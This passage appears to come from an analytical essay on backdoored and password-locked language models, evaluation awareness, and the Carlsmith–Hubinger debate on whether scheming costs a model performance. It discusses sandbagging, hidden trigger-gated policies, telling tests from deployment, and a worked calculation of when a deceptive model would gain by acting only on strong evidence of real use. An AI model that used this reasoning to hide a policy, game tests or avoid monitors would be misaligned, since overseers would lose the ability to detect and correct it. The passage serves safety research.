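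The second half of the explanation has weaker support. Tan and colleagues estimated that a model settles on an answer at the layer where its activity on questions with the same answer suddenly becomes more alike. In seven of the 28 successful models, the replacement still worked eleven or more layers after that. Either the estimate is wrong for these models, or the answer can still change after the estimated layer.

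The five failures outside circuit breaking varied. In one Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, the lock's decision was still forming in layers 24 to 26. Replacing one layer restored only 44% of the lost accuracy, while replacing every layer in the search range restored 95%. In two fine-tuned Mistral models, replacing a single layer restored almost nothing, and replacing every layer in the range restored 16% and 47%. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore spread a lock over many layers, although it usually did not.

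Circuit breaking does this deliberately, and changing one direction at one layer then restored almost nothing. Another method restored the full ability in all the password-locked models, including the circuit-broken ones. Attention stores vectors called keys and values for every token, which later tokens read. Tan and colleagues saved the password's keys and values and inserted them into runs without the password. They prove that this is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so the result confirms that the ability is still there but doesn't show where the lock is.

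In the same experiment, the models recognised the password only loosely. A wrong code in the same format worked as well as the real one, and leaving out the vertical bars around the code lowered recovery to between 60% and 70%. The training prompts had either the right password or none, so the models were not trained to reject a wrong code.

The switch also worked on a second set of science questions. Tan and colleagues reused the directions and layers they had already chosen, and 25 of the 33 models without circuit breaking still recovered at least 70%. The median recovery fell from 96% to 82%.

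### Recognising the trigger and carrying out the behaviour

These results are consistent with a small part of the network recognising the trigger and passing on a signal, while the behaviour itself runs mostly on components that the model also uses without the trigger. In the recurrent networks described earlier, several tasks similarly shared computations, and a cue selected among them.

There is fairly good evidence that only a small part of the network recognises a trigger. In Gaperon, the signal forms in a few early layers and gathers at one position, and in most of the underperforming models one direction is enough to reverse the lock. It is much less certain that the components that recognise a trigger do nothing else. No one tested whether Gaperon's early heads also handle ordinary phrases. Antoun and colleagues found features that respond almost only to the trigger, but the most selective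 ones came from autoencoders whose training data contained about fifty times as many triggers as the pretraining text.

A model also needs enough examples to learn to recognise a trigger. Triggered examples made up roughly 0.02% of Gaperon's pretraining mixture, and its triggers work up to 99% of the time. Antoun and colleagues also tried Apertus, another family of models, whose pretraining data contained 50 conversations with a trigger, repeated twice. Its trigger did not work reliably in their early tests, possibly because there were so few examples.

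The evidence for shared execution is stronger, but it comes from behaviours that need little new ability. Gaperon could already write French, and the underperforming models only had to choose a wrong letter. Kulumba and colleagues note that the trigger mechanism seems to require that the model already be competent in the target language, and German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. A triggered behaviour that the model could not otherwise perform would need new circuits.

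Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers reuse existing components in the same way. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a defence based on the idea that different triggers for the same harmful behaviour may share the mechanism that turns refusal into compliance. The defender would plant a known trigger and use it to disrupt an unknown one. Any such mechanism may not stay compact, because circuit breaking, which trains on a model's internal activity, can spread a triggered policy across half the network's layers.

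## Would a hidden policy tied to a deployment cue interfere as little

In the planted-trigger models, a small part of the network often detected the trigger, and the triggered behaviour mostly used components the model already had. This is relevant to the argument that scheming makes a model perform worse, so training is less likely to produce a model that schemes.

### Why scheming might cost performance

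Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it understands how it is being trained and performs well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He gives a probability of about 25% that standard methods would produce a schemer when they train a goal-directed model, somewhat better than humans and aware of its situation, on long and varied real-world tasks. One of his main reasons for doubt is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

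- **Deciding to perform well.** The model works out that doing well in training serves its own long-term aim.
- **Checking for an opportunity.** The model judges whether it could now act on that aim and succeed, or whether an apparent opportunity is a trap.
- **Undermining oversight early.** The model may plant flaws in code or underperform on purpose while people still control it, and then has to avoid discovery. A schemer can skip this.

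He estimates how much computation the decision to perform well would take in a network with 1,000 layers and up to 10,000 sequential steps. If the decision takes ten steps and the model must make it before starting the task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

Scheming may also have an advantage. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to perform well, so training could settle on a very simple goal. Carlsmith guesses that storing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He thinks the extra computation scheming requires probably outweighs this saving, but that both could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

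Hubinger reaches the opposite conclusion about scheming, which he calls deceptive alignment. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), he compares models that behave identically in training but have different goals. The deceptive model has the simplest goal to store, because it works out what its developers want each time it runs. That takes more computation but no extra weights. Hubinger accepts that this makes the model slower, but he doubts that developers could realistically select for speed, since they build larger models to get more computation. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fitted the training data had the highest error on new data.

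*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues instead that a well-tuned preference for speed can largely prevent deception that arises because a misaligned goal is simpler. Apart from the translation result, these arguments are about hypothetical models.

### The reply from context-conditioned networks

In the experiments in earlier sections, one plain network held 50 labelled robot tasks, and the models that Tan and colleagues locked lost little accuracy when unlocked. These results suggest that a hidden policy switched on by a deployment cue could also cause little interference. The model would store the rule "behave well unless the cue is present" rather than derive it again for each input.

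Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which the model stores the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out every time. He points out that the stored conclusion takes up space too, and that training might keep it while removing the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that simply does well in training.

The overhead argument and the reply are partly about different kinds of overhead. Interference comes from sharing weights, while Carlsmith's estimate is about the computation used on each input. A network could hold two policies without interference and still use computation on a hidden aim.

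A schemer may also not need a stored second policy, because it could work out what to do from its aim when an opportunity arises. This takes more reasoning than running a stored policy, but it requires no examples of the behaviour, whereas something has to put a stored policy into the weights. How far the results on labelled tasks carry over to a hidden policy depends on the cue, the training signal, the conflict between the policies and how much work checking takes.

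### How well models tell tests from deployment

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models by showing them transcripts and asking questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Of the transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions.

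The reported AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger open models detect tests better.

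The cues that distinguish tests from real use are far less reliable than a password. If the scores for tests and for real use follow two bell curves of equal width, and the model's threshold is halfway between them, an AUROC of 0.76 means that the model misjudges 31% of transcripts, and 0.89 means 19%. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on which models reached 0.95 for tasks where they acted as agents, which means 12% under the same assumptions.

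Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which no one has tested. The study's transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's traffic. About 11% of the variance in scores depended on which model had written the transcript, so some of what looks like recognition of a test may be a reaction to writing style.

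Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal distinction between testing and real use in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one describing the model as talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference in internal activity. At the best layer of each model, this direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. Real chats and honesty questions also differ in many other ways, so this is only moderate evidence that the models represent the difference between testing and real use.

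A judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on the honesty test. The prompts with the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely than others to produce outputs that showed it. In the Olmo models, whose developers published checkpoints from several stages of training, the internal distinction existed before any fine-tuning and became clearer after it.

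Some larger commercial models mention tests much more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. But models can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in behavioural tests the model stated its awareness in 1.1% of conversation turns, and its internal activity suggested unstated awareness in another 6.5%. A further 9.4% were unclear, and 83.0% showed no awareness.

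Developers compare how often a model mentions being tested during tests and during real use to check whether their tests are realistic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found about the same rate on safety tests as on deployment prompts, except on a test of attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It notes that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

A model can also recognise a test, and even say so, without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates these three steps. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, but another in which it had little effect on the answers of open models.

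In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. These models have a moderately good cue for telling tests from real use, but there is little evidence that it switches on a substantially different policy.

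### Whether training supports the hidden policy

The gating experiments trained the network on examples of every policy, but a hidden policy that never shows in training has no examples. The loss depends only on the model's outputs in training, so it is the same whether or not the model would behave differently in deployment. Training therefore neither teaches the hidden policy directly nor corrects it.

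Such a policy could form if the training data contains the second behaviour in some contexts and developers don't test those contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model gave misaligned answers when asked to format them as code, even when insecure code made up only 5% of its training data. Training had rewarded both policies, but ordinary questions revealed only one of them.

Hubinger describes how a hidden policy could arise without any training examples of the second behaviour. Early in training, a model picks up rough aims that happen to correlate with reward, such as heading for the side of the screen where a coin usually is. If training turns these into long-term aims, and the model understands how training works, it has a reason to perform well now and pursue them later. Its good performance in training then depends on planning ability and knowledge of the world, which training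 reinforces on every input. The same abilities would produce different behaviour when an opportunity arose. This may be the best argument that the lack of a training signal for the second behaviour does not rule out scheming.

Its weakness is that the long-term aim has to arise first. Carlsmith points out that, before a model understands its situation, training penalises such an aim whenever it lowers reward. Hubinger expects the model to understand its situation before training has refined its aims. Experiments with planted triggers do not settle the question, because researchers trained the second behaviour directly.

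Further training may leave an existing hidden policy unchanged. A weight that only the hidden policy uses gets no gradient while that policy is switched off, like the weights of silenced units in random gating. But developers often apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.001% of an unused weight, about 37% of it is left after 100,000 steps. Weights that the hidden and visible policies share will also change as the visible policy keeps learning.

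A schemer might protect its aim by performing well, because training would then put little pressure on that aim to change. Hubinger thinks this makes the aim stable, apart from the effects of regularisation, which favours simpler weights. Carlsmith is less sure, because training keeps adjusting a model that performs well. Many different aims would lead to the same good performance, so the aim could drift among them.

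Experiments with planted behaviours give evidence on both sides. Sleeper agents kept their hidden behaviour through safety training, but Taylor and colleagues recovered their models' hidden abilities with one correct demonstration. They caution that such models may be easier to correct than ones that underperform because of their own aims.

### Whether the policies conflict on the same inputs

A hidden policy that gives the same outputs as the visible one throughout training never conflicts with it on a training example. In this respect, a network can hold the two policies more easily than two labelled tasks with opposite answers.

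Training puts little pressure on a model that always behaves well to connect a deployment cue to its behaviour, as with the networks trained on one task per block. So even if the two policies interfere little, it is unclear how the second would form. A model that worked out the behaviour from a long-term aim would avoid this problem, because it could use its general planning ability instead of a trained switch.

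Conflict returns when a schemer undermines oversight during training. Carlsmith notes that training penalises any such action that departs from what it rewards. A schemer can avoid this by behaving exactly like a model that only seeks reward, but then it also does useful work for its developers, some of which might make it harder for the model to escape their control later.

### The computation needed to check the cue

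A hidden policy has to check for its cue on every input, since any input might come from real use. This check could take very little computation within a forward pass, a single pass through the network. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters might have internal activity of 4,096 numbers for each token. If one direction in that activity carries the cue, as in the probes of Heidari and colleagues, reading it takes 4,096 multiplications. A full forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter, or 8 billion per token, about two million times as many.

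This leaves out the work of computing the features that distinguish tests from real use. The Olmo results suggest that a model learns at least some of these features in pretraining. The network also runs all its layers whether or not it checks the cue, so the check only takes a small amount of capacity from other work.

Checking for the cue in written reasoning takes far more computation. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning on a task and adds 50 about whether it is in a test, it uses 2.5% more computation, which is 25 times Carlsmith's estimate for deciding to perform well. Each extra token needs a full forward pass, so the 50 tokens take about 100 million times as many multiplications as reading the cue once. A monitor could also read those tokens.

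Training that rewards short reasoning would discourage such checks but might not remove them everywhere. Hubinger expects a preference for using little computation on the average input to make deception depend on the input. The model would not be deceptive on easy inputs, where deception would only add work, but it might be on inputs that already need complex reasoning.

Current training does not reliably remove reasoning about tests either, since the rate of such reasoning rose in Sonnet 4.5. Li and colleagues also cite a finding that, during reinforcement learning that targeted only its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how its training and tests worked. Such reasoning could help a model get reward, for example if the model works out how its answers will be graded.

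### When mistakes make the hidden policy worse than always behaving well

Suppose a model meets equal numbers of tests and real opportunities, and misreads each kind with probability e. It acts on the hidden policy whenever it reads the cue as real use. Doing so in real use gains G for its hidden aim. Doing so in a test loses L, because its developers retrain or withdraw it. If the model always behaves well, it gains and loses nothing. For each pair of one test and one real opportunity, the expected gain from the hidden policy is

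(1 − e)G − eL

This is negative when e is greater than G/(G + L), and always behaving well is then better, even judged by the hidden aim.

| Loss from a mistake in testing, as a multiple of G | Error rate above which always behaving well is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

At the 19% error rate implied by the best score in Li and colleagues' benchmark, the hidden policy has a net benefit only if the loss from a mistake is less than about 4.2 times the gain. The highest error rate at which it still has a net benefit falls as tests become more common. If the loss is nine times the gain, that limit is 10% with one test for every real opportunity and about 1.1% with ten.

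A model could do better by acting only on strong evidence. With the same two bell curves, an AUROC of 0.89 and a loss of 100G for acting in a test, a model that acts whenever it classifies a situation as real use loses about 18G for each pair of one test and one real opportunity. If it acts only when the evidence favours real use by at least 100 to one, it acts in about 3.7% of real opportunities and in one test out of 4,700. Its expected gain per pair is 0.037G − 0.021G, or about 0.016G.

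That small gain depends on the extreme ends of the curves, which the benchmark does not measure. If even one test in a thousand looked as real as the clearest cases of real use, mistakes would subtract 0.1G and the cautious policy would lose too. Developers can make more realistic tests by removing the model's last answer from a real conversation and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained in such conversations, even after they had replaced several of its messages.

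If developers catch a deceptive model misbehaving in testing and retrain it, Hubinger thinks it would probably become more careful about when to act, without giving up its aim. In the calculation, this means the model demands stronger evidence that it is in real use before it acts. A model that demands enough evidence also behaves well in nearly all real use, but it could still act on a rare opportunity with a very large gain.

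### Reasoning that a good cue does not remove

With a reliable cue, a model would not have to work out each time whether it is being tested. But it would still have to judge whether acting on its hidden aim would succeed. Carlsmith compares this judgement to deciding whether to attempt a coup in a state where the police monitor everyone, control much of the information and constantly set traps. The model may also need to coordinate with other AIs, and it has to judge its chances again whenever the situation changes.

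Deception takes extra work if the model acts before it is free of oversight. Carlsmith gives the example of a guilty murder suspect, who has to invent an account of the evening and keep it consistent, while an innocent suspect only has to remember what happened. He also suggests that a model with many habits and preferences about the task itself may perform better than one that does the task only for a distant aim, though he gives this argument little weight.

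Developers can increase this burden. Carlsmith suggests limiting a model's time and computation, making it plan in writing that people can read, and setting traps that are harder to recognise. But each limit may also make the model less useful. The burden also depends on how capable the model is compared with the people and AI systems overseeing it. People often deceive others successfully, and an adult can easily fool children in a game of bluffing.

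Training can select against this reasoning only if it lowers the model's reward during training. If the model checks for a cue that takes little computation to detect, and plans only when the cue indicates real use, the planning does not lower its reward in training, however much computation it takes. But the model then has to carry out the plan without having practised it, using abilities it learned on other tasks. If it plans ahead during training, the extra work competes with the task. Even then, training would have to be sensitive to differences as small as 0.1% of computation to select against it, and Carlsmith doubts that it would be. He notes that a model's performance may vary more with how much space it has for written reasoning or when its developers stop training.
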